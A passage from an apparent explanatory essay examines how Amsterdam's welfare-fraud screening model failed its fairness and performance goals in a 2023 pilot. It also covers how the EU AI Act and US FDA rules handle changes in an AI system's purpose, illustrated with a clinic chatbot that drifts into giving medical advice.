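Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city therefore had to decide what it meant by fairness. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

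That share equals the share flagged multiplied by the proportion of flags that are wrong. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.70% while still flagging 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, only 25.8% of those flags would have been wrong. The proportion for Dutch applicants was 39.6%, so the gap on the third measure would have grown. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. But a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

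The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases hadn't, and less weight to the others.

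On the earlier applications, the correction almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. But among people who needed no investigation, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. A bias report covering only nationality would have made the new version look like a clear improvement.

### What the live pilot showed

From June to August 2023, the city ran the corrected model on all incoming applications, with real consequences for the applicants it flagged. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also did not achieve its main purpose, because the number of investigations went up and each was hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

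Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the remaining bias. Poor performance would also have been a good reason, since the model caused more investigations without finding errors more reliably.

The training data probably explains some of the extra flags. More than half of its past cases had needed investigation, but staff using the old process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The table implies that the first version caught about 44% of the Dutch applications that needed investigation. If 7% of applications needed investigation and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 31 applicants per thousand and wrongly flag about 240. These figures are only illustrative, because the pilot used a later version and the true share that needed investigation is uncertain. A higher cut-off would have produced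 fewer flags.

The reversal in bias is harder to explain. The correction depended on past decisions that the city admitted were partly subjective, so it may have overcorrected when the applicants or the investigators changed. Some differences could also be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. Because the model replaced the old screening completely, the city couldn't compare the two on the same stream of applications. It could have assigned some applications at random to each method, as the English hospitals did with their X-ray queue.

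Outsiders know this because the city gave reporters unusual access. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them totals for eight demographic characteristics, in three sets of data, before and after the correction. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. But the reporters could examine measures the city hadn't chosen. Readers of a New York audit usually get only one table of ratios.

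### Changed use under the EU AI Act

Amsterdam's model served the same purpose in the pilot as in the earlier tests. If a system's purpose changes, an earlier assessment may no longer apply at all, and the law has to specify who must notice the change and repeat the tests.

The European Union's AI Act classes tools for screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk, and places its main duties for them on their providers. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. It must assess the system for its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that can be expected from the way people behave.

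Under the Act, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. The same happens if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

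The EU has postponed the high-risk duties through amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

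Suppose the clinic with the appointment chatbot is in the EU and these duties apply. The manager rewrites the chatbot's instructions and adds "Ask about your symptoms" to the website. This changes the chatbot's purpose, so the clinic has to work out whether the new purpose is high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, and software that helps diagnose patients may count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital could fall into either category, while one that gives general advice about colds might fall into neither.

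If the new use is high-risk, the clinic becomes the provider and must make sure the chatbot is tested and assessed for that use. The supplier must give the clinic the information and technical access it reasonably needs, unless the supplier had clearly said that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, a small clinic would have the duties of a software company but no right under Article 25 to the supplier's help.

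Now suppose the AI company updates its language model and, without anyone intending it, the chatbot begins answering questions about symptoms that it used to pass to staff. The supplier still describes the chatbot in its documents as only managing appointments, so the stated purpose hasn't changed, and Article 25 probably doesn't make anyone a new provider. A patient's question about chest pain is easy to foresee, but the Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems, and a booking chatbot isn't one. The clinic might still be liable under other laws if a patient came to harm. But the AI Act wouldn't require anyone to repeat the tests unless a regulator could show that the real purpose had changed, for example because the supplier had started to advertise the new answers.

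### Approved changes and off-label use of US medical devices

The United States has a more developed system for changes to medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve some future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA expects such a plan to have three parts:

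- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the data and pass marks;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

For example, a company that makes retinal software could plan to add a second camera. It would specify how many patients to photograph with the new camera and what sensitivity and specificity the software must reach. Under the plan, the company could release the change without another application only if the software met those targets. The company has to notice the change and run the tests, using methods the FDA has already reviewed.

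A maker can't use the plan to give a device an entirely new purpose. Retinal software authorised to find diabetic retinopathy would need a new review before its maker could sell it to detect glaucoma, even if the maker had written a good test protocol.

US law gives doctors more freedom than manufacturers. When treating their own patients, doctors can use a legally marketed device for a condition that isn't on its label, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer generally can't promote the device for that use without authorisation, but the FDA doesn't conclude that the manufacturer intends the use merely because the manufacturer knows about it. Off-label use can therefore become common without anyone having to repeat the original trial.

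Neither rule fits the clinic's chatbot well. Federal law excludes administrative software, including software for appointment schedules, from the definition of a medical device. The booking chatbot therefore needs no FDA authorisation and has no change control plan. If the supplier added advice about symptoms, the chatbot could become a medical device, and the supplier would have to find out whether it needed authorisation and test it for the new use. The freedom to use devices off-label wouldn't help, because the chatbot isn't an authorised device and no doctor chooses to use it for a particular patient.

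If the use changed by accident, the FDA would have to establish whether the supplier intended the new use. The agency can consider the product's design, the circumstances of its sale and the company's claims. Somebody would have to read the conversations to find the symptom answers, and a supplier that knew about them for months and left them in place would have a weaker defence than one that removed them as soon as it found out.

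New York City has proposed a rule that, according to WilmerHale, would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI chatbot, provide a way to reach a person, and keep logs of all covered conversations for three years. The city has also proposed a rule that companies can't avoid liability under its consumer protection laws by blaming their technology. If these rules covered the clinic, an investigator could use the logs to find out when the chatbot had started giving medical advice. Patients would be better protected if the clinic's contract required the supplier to report model changes, check a sample of conversations every month, and switch off symptom answers until someone had tested them.
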